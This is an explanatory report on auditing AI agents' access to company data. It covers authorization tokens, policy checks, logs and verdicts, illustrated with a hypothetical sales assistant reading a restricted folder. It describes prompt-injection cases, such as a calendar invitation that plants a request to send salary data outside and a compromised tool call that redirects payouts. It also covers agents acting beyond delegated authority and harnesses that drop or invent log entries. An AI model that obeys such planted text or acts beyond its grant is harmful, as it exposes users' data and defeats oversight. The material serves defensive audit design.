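# Auditing what AI agents read: the records needed to verify that access restrictions were honoured

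## How an agent reads company data and where its actions are recorded

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps, with a language model choosing each step. A tool can be almost anything outside the model, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a web page download. Companies connect agents to their e-mail, shared drives and customer databases so that employees can ask for a result without searching for the information themselves. What the agent may read depends on the employee's own access and the company's rules. Auditing an agent's reading means using records to check afterwards whether it kept to those limits.

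That check is fairly easy with conventional software, because programmers decide in advance which data each function touches, but an agent finds its route while it works. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that two routes to the same goal can touch different resources, and that permission for one need not cover the other. A good briefing is therefore no evidence that the agent kept to its access restrictions while preparing it. The number of possible routes is also growing fast. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

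In this hypothetical example, Maria Okafor sells laboratory equipment. Her employer has given her a sales assistant, an agent that can read her mailbox, the company's shared drive, its CRM (customer relationship management system, the database of customers, contacts and deals) and the public web. At 10:00 one Tuesday, she asks it for a briefing on Brandt Clinics, a customer she will call that afternoon. The shared drive contains a project folder, Heron, with the prices the company plans to offer Brandt. Maria is on the Heron team at 10:00, but an administrator removes her at 10:12, while the assistant is still working. She can no longer open the folder, and the assistant should not be able to either, because it acts for her. It finishes at 10:25. Some weeks later, the company wants to know whether the assistant read anything in Heron after 10:12.

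### One request, step by step

Before the run, Maria signs in to an authorization server, the system that issues permissions, and approves the assistant's request for access. The server records a grant, which is permission for a named agent to do certain things for a principal. A principal is a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority an action relies on. Here, the principal is Maria. The grant's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers. The server then issues an access token, a credential that the assistant presents to the drive or the CRM in place of Maria's password.

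*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for agents under OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your files" screens. The token typically carries the scope and identifiers for the agent, the user the agent acts for, and the service that may accept the token. The paper is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the Internet. An IETF working group adopted it in September 2026, which moves it closer to becoming a standard, though it is still some way off.

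The language model only produces text. The ordinary code around it, called the harness, assembles the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. The loop starts at 10:00, when the harness sends the model a prompt containing Maria's request, the company's standing instructions and a description of every available tool. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a drive search for "Brandt prices".

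That reply is only a proposal, and the rest of the system still has to decide whether to act on it, as Surapani and colleagues note. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a requested action. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the part of an access control mechanism that works out the decision from the applicable policies. An enforcement point then allows or blocks the call accordingly. The two may run in one program or on separate machines. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets out a common interface through which an enforcement point can request a decision, regardless of how the decision point works internally.

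If the answer is yes, the harness attaches the token to the search and sends it to the drive. The harness keeps the token from the model, as Kasselman and colleagues require, because text planted in a document could trick the model into revealing it. The drive validates the token, applies its own permissions and returns three files, one of them from Heron. This search is a retrieval event, meaning a single search or read that returns stored content to the agent, whether or not the agent uses it.

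The harness adds the files to the prompt and calls the model again. If the Heron file mentions a discount that someone promised by e-mail, the model's next tool call may well be a mailbox search for that promise. An outsider can also steer the next call by hiding instructions in a document. Whatever the assistant read at 10:06 may still be in its prompt at 10:20, and Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can remain available after access to its source is lost. The loop continues until the model or the harness marks the task as done.

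### Four places to restrict access

The bluntest way to keep the assistant out of Heron is to withhold the drive search tool, because a model without that tool on its list cannot call it, at least not through that harness. But Maria's assistant needs the drive for other things, so somebody has to check what the model does with the tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three limit which tools or actions the model can use, but by default none of them checks the values in a tool call against a policy before running it.

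To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed, compromised model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system. A gate that compared the account number with a list the operator had approved blocked the same call. Operators cannot rely on the model to avoid such calls either. In a companion test of 27 models, attackers' text presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. Cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and flagship models 19%. Developers can add the missing check to these toolkits, so the finding concerns defaults. The same gap affects reading, because a drive tool that accepts a folder name will accept any folder name unless there are further checks.

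The token's scope limits what the assistant can do, but often only slightly. A scope such as `files.read` lets the assistant read files, but Surapani and colleagues observe that it does not encode the task or the relevant documents. It also contains no reference to Heron. If Maria's token runs until 11:00, it is as valid at 10:13 as it was at 10:11, unless someone revokes it or the drive checks it with the authorization server.

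The drive itself is better placed, since it holds the permission list for each folder. It can refuse to open a Heron file, and its search index can leave Heron out of the results for anyone who is not on the team. Both filters depend on the drive correctly identifying who is asking. Surapani and colleagues write that a check at the service can often identify only the holder of the credential, not the chain of people and programs behind it.

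Company policy may also forbid a read that the tool list, the token and the drive would all allow. One such rule is "Use a customer's e-mail only for work on that customer's account". The decision point can apply only the parts of the policy that someone has turned into code. The rest still applies to the assistant but is not technically enforced. Policy can also treat reading and sharing separately. According to Zhou and Zhang, access to a document need not include authority to send it anywhere.

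Users can set some limits themselves, but the options vary considerably between products. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, works through a remote browser, and they found no way to define permissions for it. Kasselman and colleagues do not count a click on "approve" in an agent's own window as authorisation until it corresponds to a grant from the authorization server.

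Surapani and colleagues find a trade-off in where a company puts its check. A check close to the model can take the task into account but is easier to bypass, while one close to the data is hard to bypass but has little information about the task. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The assistant proposes to fetch the salary from the personnel system and then e-mail it. A check inside the agent's runtime can refuse both calls because it has access to the task and the origin of the request. A gateway at the e-mail service receives only a valid token and an outside recipient, so unless the token carries more information, it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks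 at several of these points at once.

### What a valid token leaves open

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that had permission to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user gave that file's name as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler destroyed the file.

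An agent can expose restricted data without an attacker or any deception. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent fetches them because it has access for administrative work, and every credential involved is genuine.

The same thing could happen in Maria's run. Suppose the company, to save trouble, had the assistant sign in to the drive under a service account that can open every folder. At 10:15 the assistant opens a Heron file. The drive allows the read because the token is genuine and unexpired, its scope covers reading files, and the service account has rights to the folder. But the read was unauthorised, because Maria had lost her access three minutes earlier and the assistant had no right to read Heron files except on her behalf. Hardy traced the compiler's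 mistake to its having two sources of authority and no way to keep them apart. The assistant is in much the same position, since it takes its tasks from Maria and its access from a service account.

A token that identifies Maria works better, provided the drive looks up her current rights at every read. If the system checks only at the start and remembers the answer, the 10:15 read again succeeds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a check at the start is not enough for long chains of agents that delegate to one another, and that a permission change during a task has to interrupt them. An auditor who holds a valid token therefore still has to find out whose authority the agent was using and what that person could read at that moment, which depends on the fields the systems recorded.

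### Who writes the records

Maria's run can leave traces with five parties, and none of them has the whole of it.

| Writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, tool calls with their arguments, results, use of memory | Anything that bypasses the harness |
| Authorization server | Grants, tokens and their withdrawal | The individual reads |
| Policy decision point | Each request it receives, its ruling and the rule behind it | Calls that never reach it, and what happened after the ruling |
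| Mail, drive or CRM service | The account behind each request and the item it returned | Usually the task, and sometimes the person behind the account |
| Network gateway | Connections to outside systems, with their times and destinations | Anything that does not cross the network at that point |

The harness writes the agent log. The mail, file, CRM and web systems write service logs, whose contents vary by product. The agent log is usually the fullest, because only the harness has both the model's requests and the returned content, but it is also the one an outsider has most reason to doubt. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) base trust in a record on who wrote it and who could change it. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, another IETF draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) accept that an agent's record of itself can be useful,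 but say it cannot by itself give a third party evidence that nobody can later disown.

The auditor also wants an independent record of the same actions, written by a system that the agent and its harness cannot alter. The drive's service log would qualify, as long as the assistant has no administrator rights over the drive. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a design in which the user's software, the agent and the service each write their own records and pass along shared identifiers, so that someone can match the entries later.

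Settings cannot replace these records. The permission list on Heron can show that the assistant should have had no access after 10:12, but not whether it opened a file at 10:15. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did.

Most companies seem unable to match the entries. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

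Even they would find parts of Maria's run hard to check. The websites that the assistant visited keep logs, but her employer is unlikely to obtain them, so the network gateway may hold the only independent record of that part of the run. Suppose also that the assistant summarised a Heron file at 10:06, saved the summary in its memory, which the harness keeps, and went back to it at 10:20. It would not have contacted the drive or the authorization server the second time, so the only record of that reading would be whatever the harness logged.

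## Stating the restriction as a claim that records can settle

Suppose the company first says of Maria's run, "The assistant respected its permissions", but the assistant opened a Heron file at 10:15 under a service account. Two competent auditors could read the same logs and disagree about whether the claim is true, because "permissions" can mean the token's scope, which covered the read, or Maria's own access, which had ended. The claim also doesn't specify whether going back to a saved summary counts as reading, or what to conclude if part of the drive's log is missing.

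The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues recommends judging an agent's compliance by comparing recorded evidence with a versioned policy. It leaves the policy and the criteria for compliance to each company. Zhao and colleagues offer a method for filling that gap. They call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the decision rule that turns the records into a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

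The company has to set all four before anyone reads the logs. Otherwise, someone who had already seen the 10:15 entry could choose a period that ends at 10:14, or decide that opening a file through a search does not count. Zhao and colleagues take the idea from professional assurance work, where a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained before accepting an engagement.

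Some policies cannot be stated as claims that a log can settle. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, translated the US health privacy rule HIPAA into logic so that a program could check hospital records against it. Of the 84 clauses on sending patient data, they estimated that the program could settle every condition in 17, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. The rest depended more heavily on human judgement, such as whether a hospital believed a death to be suspicious. Checking "Use a customer's e-mail only for work on that customer's account" also requires judgement, but records can settle whether an agent followed "Open Heron files only for current members of the Heron team".

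### Three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action in its scope met a policy:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent took an action within the scope and that this action broke the policy. If the breach consists in something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in the scope, and each of those actions met the policy.
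- **Undecidable:** anything else. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the matter.

One proven breach is therefore enough to contradict a claim, even if half the other records are lost. Supporting a claim is much harder. An auditor who finds a thousand reads proper still cannot support the claim if the assistant could have made another read that left no entry.

The third verdict has a long history. Garg and colleagues treated each condition as true, false or unknown, and their program returned the unsettled part of the policy to be checked when more records arrived. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, applied the same idea to single actions by agents, and Zhao and colleagues extended it to claims about many actions. *Operational Identity* (2026), which uses a similar scheme for a different kind of audit, warns that if a company reports undecided cases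 as passes, a system that nobody can examine could appear compliant.

### The e-mail case

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with an example resembling a law firm, using records they constructed themselves. The firm's document agent can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its policy P-7, version 3, is more exact. Any email sent outside the firm with an attachment must fall within a grant from the authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sends the email.

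The auditable version of the claim is that every e-mail with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 complied with P-7, version 3. This is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out e-mails without attachments and accepts one approval for a batch of documents. An auditor can check this claim against the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external e-mail must pass through.

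At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration (state A), which lets the agent e-mail any domain and includes an approval step. The auditor cannot tell from this whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration contains no record of e-mails.

The logs then arrive and show that one e-mail met P-7 (state B). The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user, Alvarez, approved a grant for a specific recipient and attachment. The agent logged the e-mail under that grant three seconds later, and the gateway delivered it one second after that, with the same recipient and hash. Verifying the claim for the whole month still requires matching records for every other delivery.

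Another e-mail went to a press address on 6 March (state C). The agent's log contains a confirmation from Alvarez's account in the chat window, but no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no grant covering it. This single e-mail contradicts the March claim.

The verdict depends on the difference between a confirmation and a grant. The agent's interface wrote the confirmation, which shows only that the interface registered a click under that account. A server outside the agent's control issues a grant under P-7 after the user signs in there and approves a particular recipient and file. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the agent turn the click into a grant before acting, for example through an approval request that the server sends to the user's phone. They concede that the existing protocol for such requests is poorly suited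 to confirmations in the middle of a task. Alvarez may well have wanted to send the e-mail, which is consistent with the verdict. Even a grant would not show what Alvarez understood when approving it.

For another e-mail, the auditor again finds no grant, but the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration (state D). The agent's entry also lacks a correlation identifier, a value written into several logs so that entries about the same action can be matched. The verdict is undecidable because the grant may have existed and been lost with the log. In state C, the missing grant contradicted the claim only because the server's log was complete. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

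Finally, the agent's log carries valid signatures and lists three external e-mails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account (state E). The server has no grant for the fourth. That e-mail may be a breach, but a person may have sent it from the same account, so it stays undecidable until another record identifies the sender. If the gateway had recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could have settled the question.

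### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that some records cannot support a claim, however carefully an auditor reads them. They call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Two different versions of Maria's Tuesday would produce the same agent log. In the first, the assistant never opened Heron after 10:12. In the second, it opened a Heron file at 10:15 and the harness didn't log the read. A rule that uses only this log must give both versions the same verdict. Since "supported" would be wrong for the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

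The argument works for any agent and any policy. Even if the claim is true on a given day, no sound rule can support it if a breach that the harness did not log would have left the independent records unchanged. Signing the agent log does not help, because the signatures remain valid when an action is never logged.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, state the underlying condition as a formula. Let *r*(*h*) be the records that a history *h* leaves behind, and *c*(*h*) whether the claim is true in that history. The records are sufficient for the claim exactly when, for every pair of possible histories,

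*r*(*h*₁) = *r*(*h*₂) implies *c*(*h*₁) = *c*(*h*₂).

A single pair like the two Tuesdays is enough to violate this condition. The same reasoning applies to permissions. If the harness's entry is the only record that Maria was still on the Heron team at 10:15, the same entry could exist even if she was not.

The proof requires independent evidence that rules out a hidden breach. A second record of every action can provide this, but a data centre's log showing that the assistant's machine was switched off from 10:12 would do equally well. For an agent that is running, a second record of its actions is usually the practical choice.

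### Testing the assumptions

The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the authorization server, are outside the audited party's control and accurately record whatever passes through them.

Omissions happen even without bad intent. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran the coding harness SWE-agent as released and found that in 19 of 28 runs its records lacked tool calls the model had made. For example, when the model requested several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

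The assumption that the audited party never invents anything is less secure. Dai and colleagues also made another harness insert sentences that the model had never produced, and the log still passed its integrity check, as it did in all 28 runs with a planted omission or invention. If a harness can invent entries as well as omit them, even more histories fit the same log, so the agent log still cannot support a claim. It also becomes less reliable for contradicting one, because an entry for a Heron read would no longer prove that the read happened. The auditor would need the drive's entry as well.

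Agent software rarely keeps independent records. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. The second record therefore has to come from the services or from something the company adds. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for what the agent did there, using a key the agent never holds.

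An independent writer can also lose entries. Shaw (2026, *No Decision Without a Record*) tested a policy decision point that saves each decision before sending it to the client. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of induced failure, no decision that a client had received was missing from the record. Shaw then changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before it was safely on disk. Crashes in five further runs erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, and the shortened log still passed its integrity checks.

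Even a complete log of decisions does not show what the assistant did. In Shaw's 70 runs, 287 recorded decisions never reached the client, and another 4,548 arrived after the two-second deadline, when the client software would have stopped waiting. An "allow" entry at 10:15 would therefore not prove that the assistant opened the file.

The remaining problem is that some actions may never reach the independent writer. *guardscope* (2026) compared the checks made by agent controls with records from the operating system's kernel and found that a control covers only the channels that pass through it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) proves that its automated check of a record settles compliance exactly, provided every tool call passes through the gate. A company can come closer to meeting that condition by keeping all passwords and tokens on the gateway, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) does,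 so that an agent that bypasses the gateway has no credentials to use.

Brömme (2026) argues in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that an auditor can judge whether a log is complete only by comparing it with a list of expected events that does not come from the log itself. If the auditor draws the list from the log, a missing event will be absent from both, and the comparison will not reveal it.

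Maria's case is easier than most in this respect because a file on the drive can reach the assistant only through the drive. The drive's log is therefore a natural place to look for every read of the file. The log cannot show later use of copies, such as the summary in the assistant's memory.

Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method on real audits. The nearest experiment is a small one on evaluating agents in a simulated market. Zhu and Chang fixed a list of 30 runs before starting them, then checked the results with a program that could pass them, reject them or leave them undecided. The completeness check passed when the program had all the evidence. When they withheld the final record of one run, the program correctly left completeness undecided. It could detect the gap only because the list had been fixed in advance.

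### What a bare action log leaves open

A complete and accurate log can still lack the information needed to settle the claim. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers a bare action log, which records that an action took place, when it happened, and whether a system permitted it. The drive's log might contain this entry: "10:15, file 8841, read, allowed". The entry doesn't connect file 8841 with Heron, or the read with Maria's removal from the team.

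Janssen argues that a record can answer a factual question about particular events only if it contains a typing, which assigns the events to the category the rule covers, and the relation on which the answer depends. The entry for file 8841 doesn't identify it as a Heron file or show that the read came after Maria's access ended.

The paper applies this test to four findings. A bare log cannot settle whether protected data left a controlled environment, because it does not classify the data or the destination. It cannot settle whether a person was able to intervene, because it does not show who had the authority and enough time to do so. It also cannot settle whether an information barrier held. One agent may be permitted to read a confidential deal room and another to write to a trading desk, but the barrier is breached if the second agent's message draws on what the first agent read.

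Maria's company needs the fourth finding, which is whether delegated authority was valid when the agent used it. A log of uses can't establish this because it doesn't record whether someone had granted the authority, whether it covered the action, or whether anyone had revoked it by then.

Nian and colleagues reach a similar result for single fields. If a policy requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the policy is undecidable, however many other events the system logs. Maria's company still could not tell whether the restriction was honoured if it logged more reads without recording the folder or the person behind each request.

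The missing information can come from another record, since Janssen asks only for an equivalent form of it. The drive's folder history could show that file 8841 was in Heron at 10:15. Today's folder list could be wrong about this, because someone may have moved the file since. Janssen claims only that typing and relation are necessary. A record with both may still be false, and Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, likewise finds that a false decision record can pass every mechanical check. Janssen has planned an experiment in which expert panels try to answer the four questions from different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results. The criterion would fail if the panel with bare logs did as well as the panel with full records.

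### The restriction as a claim

Maria's company can replace "The assistant respected its permissions" with a claim an auditor can check. This worksheet adapts the one that Zhao and colleagues filled in for the e-mail case. The policy and date are hypothetical, and nobody has read the logs yet.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "The assistant respected its permissions." |
| Auditable claim | Every read that the sales assistant made on the shared drive for Maria Okafor in the period below met policy D-2, version 5. |
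| Policy and version | D-2, version 5: an agent may read a Heron file for an employee only while that employee is on the Heron team. Membership ends when the team list records the removal. A valid token or service account does not extend it. |
| Actions and period | File reads, and searches that return text from files, on 10 November 2026 from 10:12, when Maria left the team, to 10:25, when the run ended |
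| Records and writers | Access log and folder history (the drive); history of the Heron team list (the company directory); grants and tokens (the authorization server); tool calls (the harness) |
| Contradicted if | The drive's log shows that the assistant read a file for Maria that was then in Heron, and a complete team history shows that she was not a member at that moment |
| Supported if | The drive's log is complete for the period and identifies all of the assistant's reads for Maria, and the folder history shows that none of those files was in Heron at the time |
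| Undecidable if | Neither condition is met; the auditor names the missing record or field |
| Out of reach | Whether the assistant reused Heron content that it had read before 10:12; copies outside the drive |

The claim is much narrower than the original sentence. It does not cover the mailbox, the CRM, the web, or the summary that the assistant saved at 10:06 and used again at 10:20. A company that wants to restrict such reuse needs a separate claim, with records of what the harness stored and put back into the prompt.

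The team history has to be complete for the same reason as the grant log in the e-mail case. Another administrator might have put Maria back on the team at 10:14, which would make a read at 10:15 legitimate. An export that shows only her removal cannot rule that out.

The service account causes the most trouble. If several agents share it and the drive records only the account name, a Heron read at 10:15 could belong to any of them, as with the fourth e-mail in state E. If the harness log has no matching read, the auditor cannot tell whether the harness failed to log it or another agent made it. To prevent this, the company would have to arrange before the run for the drive to record which agent made each request and for whom.

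## What to record for each tool call and each retrieval

To check a single read against policy D-2, an auditor needs to know the file, the person, the time and who was on the Heron team list at that time. If the systems did not save one of these during the run, it may be impossible to recover weeks later.

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by its chain of principals, operation, target, arguments, delegated scope, time and session, and evidence of where the content behind it came from. An audit also needs the controls' decision and the outcome, so the following record includes both.

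| Field | What to record | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identifier and version | Which program acted? |
| Principals | The user and every agent in between, in order | For whom did it act? |
| Grant and scope | Grant identifier, issuing server, scope at the time | Who gave this permission, and how far did it extend? |
| Tool and arguments | Exact values, as proposed and as sent | What did the agent ask for? |
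| Target and version | Permanent identifier, version or hash, folder at the time | What did it reach? |
| Permission version | Policy version, and the revision of any list the policy relies on | Which access rules were in force? |
| Decision and rule | Allow, deny or escalate, with the rule that matched | Why did the call go ahead or stop? |
| Approval | Approver, text shown, time, exact action covered | Did a person agree to this action? |
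| Times | Proposal, decision, dispatch, completion | Did it happen before or after a change? |
| Result | Status, error, identifiers and hash of what came back | What did the agent receive? |
| Correlation identifier | One value shared with the other logs | Which entries elsewhere concern this call? |

### Who acted, and with whose permission

Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the lifetime of that identity. The record should also include the agent's version, because an update can change how the harness handles permissions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log format for disputes over what an agent did, which also includes hashes of the agent's program, its tools and any packages it has loaded.

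The harness can copy the agent and the user from the token into its entry. When the agent acts on its own behalf, as in a nightly job, writing "none" in the user field shows that the harness didn't simply fail to fill it in. If the assistant passes a search on to another agent, the entry needs the whole chain from Maria to that agent, because the agent's name alone doesn't show that the search was for her. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the receiving agent record which agent made the request, the corresponding entry in that agent's log, and how much authority came with the request.

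The grant's identifier lets the auditor find the grant in the authorization server's log. The agent log should not contain the token, because anyone who can read the log might be able to use the token. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token identifier or a hash instead.

### What the agent asked for and what it reached

Whether a tool call is legitimate can depend on one argument. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two banking tasks in which an agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate task, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appeared in the transaction lookup. In the attacked task, it goes to an account number that appeared only in the text of an e-mail. A log of tool names would be identical for both. In replays of recorded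 runs, a rule that checked the recipient against earlier account data raised a false alarm on 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, compared with 11 for a rule based only on the type of action. The recipient check also caught somewhat fewer attacks.

For reads, the arguments that matter are the folder, the query and any filters, but these may not identify what the agent reached. A query such as "Brandt prices" could match dozens of files, and a path such as `Heron/offer.xlsx` may lead to a different file after someone renames the original. The entry therefore needs the drive's permanent identifier for the file, the folder it was in at the time, and its version. The version is needed because the file may have been edited by the time an auditor opens it.

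The result field should hold what the service returned. Bindschaedler and colleagues specify the observable outcome and exclude the agent's interpretation of it. This is sensible because a model can write "I found no prices" after a search that returned several prices.

### Which rules applied

A permission version identifies the exact access rules in force when a component made its decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues include the policy version in their record, but the version number of the policy text would not be enough in Maria's case, because D-2 was at version 5 at both 10:11 and 10:13, while the Heron team list had changed in between. The entry therefore also needs the list's revision, such as "Heron team, revision 118". The harness usually cannot find this out itself, so the component that consulted the list has to log the revision or return it with the decision.

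The entry needs to include the matched rule because more than one rule can produce an "allow". Suppose another rule lets administrators open every folder, and the assistant's service account has administrator rights. A Heron read at 10:15 would then pass under the administrators' rule, although D-2 forbids it. If the entry names the rule, the auditor can find the mistake in minutes.

*AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes "decision rationale" among seven suggested fields. A rule number is much more useful in this field than the model's own explanation, because an auditor can look up the rule and apply it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave model reasoning out of their record because it varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's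 contract may forbid logging it.

### Approvals, times and matching entries

The approval field should include the text the approver saw, because a click on "approve" means little without it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also want a signature or token that ties the approver to the particular action.

An empty approval field is hard to interpret. Kekatos and colleagues found no explicit approvals in 6,899 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents. Each run contains a single message from the user, so the user never gets a turn to approve anything. Agents in τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, have to ask before they change data, and 1,039 of 1,980 runs contained explicit permission before the change. Separate log values for "not required", "asked and refused" and "asked, no answer" would help an auditor.

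Kekatos and colleagues examined three public collections of agent runs and found no real timestamps in any of them, only the order of the calls. Order is enough to show that an approval came before a deletion in the same run, but not whether a read came before or after 10:12, when an administrator changed a list in a different system. If a harness runs several calls at once, the order can also be misleading because it may reflect only which call finished first. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow a tag that marks such calls as a group.

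The correlation identifier links these records to the other logs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a convention for carrying trace identifiers in the `_meta` field of each request. The tool's server can then log the same value as the harness. If the tool calls the drive, it has to pass the value on, and the drive has to save it. An identifier for each call also ties a result to the request that produced it. Kekatos and colleagues rely on this link to reject planted text that looks like a tool result but matches no request the agent made.

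### Proposed, dispatched and completed calls

A call can stop or change at several points between the model's reply and the drive's response. The decision point may refuse it. The harness may add a default folder before sending it, so the drive receives arguments the model did not write. The drive may also return the file after the harness has stopped waiting.

If the harness writes a single entry at the end, these cases are difficult to tell apart. With separate entries, a proposal without a dispatch means that, according to the harness's records, no request went out. A dispatch without a completion leaves open whether the drive returned the file, so the auditor has to check the drive's log. If the proposed and dispatched arguments differ, the harness changed the request, which matters when the company is trying to find out whether the model or the surrounding code specified a forbidden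 folder.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record the proposed action, the command actually sent and its effects as separate fields of one event. Separate entries are safer if the harness saves each one before taking the next step, because evidence that it contacted the drive will then survive a crash just afterwards. Proposals need to be saved this way too, because the SWE-agent runs that Dai and colleagues examined were missing tool calls that the harness had rejected.

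### Refused calls

Many logging systems were designed to find faults, and AWS warns against recording only errors. An access audit can have the opposite problem if the log contains only successful reads. A run in which the assistant never requested Heron would then look the same as one in which it requested Heron eleven times and the drive denied access each time.

Those runs call for different responses. Eleven refusals might mean that a document contained hidden instructions, or that the assistant was still using a file list it had made before 10:12. Refusals can also explain what the agent did next. Suppose the drive refuses access to file 8841 at 10:14, and a minute later the assistant searches Maria's mailbox for an attachment with the same name. The search looks ordinary on its own, but the earlier refusal gives an auditor reason to check whether the assistant got the prices by another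 route.

A refused read does not contradict the claim about D-2, because that policy restricts reading but not requests to read. However, a "deny" entry does not prove that the read failed. An enforcement point might have ignored the decision, so the auditor also needs the drive's entry for the same call.

Refusals can come from the authorization server, the decision point, the drive or the user, so the entry should record which one refused and why. "Escalate" needs its own value because a call waiting for a person's decision has been neither allowed nor denied. The later decision should refer back to that call.

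### One search, many documents

Permission filters in search engines usually leave out restricted documents without an error message, so the agent receives a shorter list with no sign that anything is missing. One search can also involve many documents. The record of a retrieval therefore needs more fields than the record of an ordinary tool call.

Suppose that the assistant searches the drive for "Brandt prices" at 10:14, two minutes after Maria left the Heron team. The drive's index finds five matching files. Its permission filter removes two of them because they are in Heron. The drive returns four passages from the remaining three files, and the harness, which has limited room in the prompt, gives the model two of those passages. The record should contain four lists:

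- **Candidates found:** the five files that matched, with their versions.
- **Candidates removed:** the two Heron files, with the rule and permission version that excluded them.
- **Passages returned:** the four passages that left the drive, each with its file, its position and a hash.
- **Passages placed in the prompt:** the two passages that the model received.

The log should include every passage retrieved, even though only those in the prompt could have influenced the model's next reply. If the filter failed and the drive returned a Heron passage, which the harness then dropped for lack of room, the assistant would still have retrieved restricted text. The claim about D-2 counts that as a read, but a log of only the passages in the prompt would omit it. The passage might also remain in the harness's memory and enter a later prompt.

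An auditor also can't tell from the prompt alone why Heron is absent. The filter may have removed it, the index search may never have found it, or it may have ranked too low to be returned. Only the first case is evidence that the restriction worked. If Heron ranked too low, a slightly different query could have returned it.

Some search engines apply permissions first and search only the remaining files, so they produce no list of removed candidates. The closest substitute is a record of the exact filter condition the engine applied and the version of the permissions it was based on. An auditor could then test whether that condition would have excluded file 8841.

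Any list of removed files should go to the audit log and stay out of the agent's results, because a file name such as "Brandt discount, final offer" reveals part of what the folder restriction was meant to protect.

*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed model for governing AI in companies, sets out a minimum record for retrieval: the query, the user or agent, the access decision, the identifiers and versions of the sources, and a reason code for allowing, denying or redacting. The reason code covers files that were removed and, under "redact", files that the agent received with parts masked. The list does not distinguish what the search returned from what entered the prompt, so a company that adopts it should record the two separately.

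### How the published lists compare

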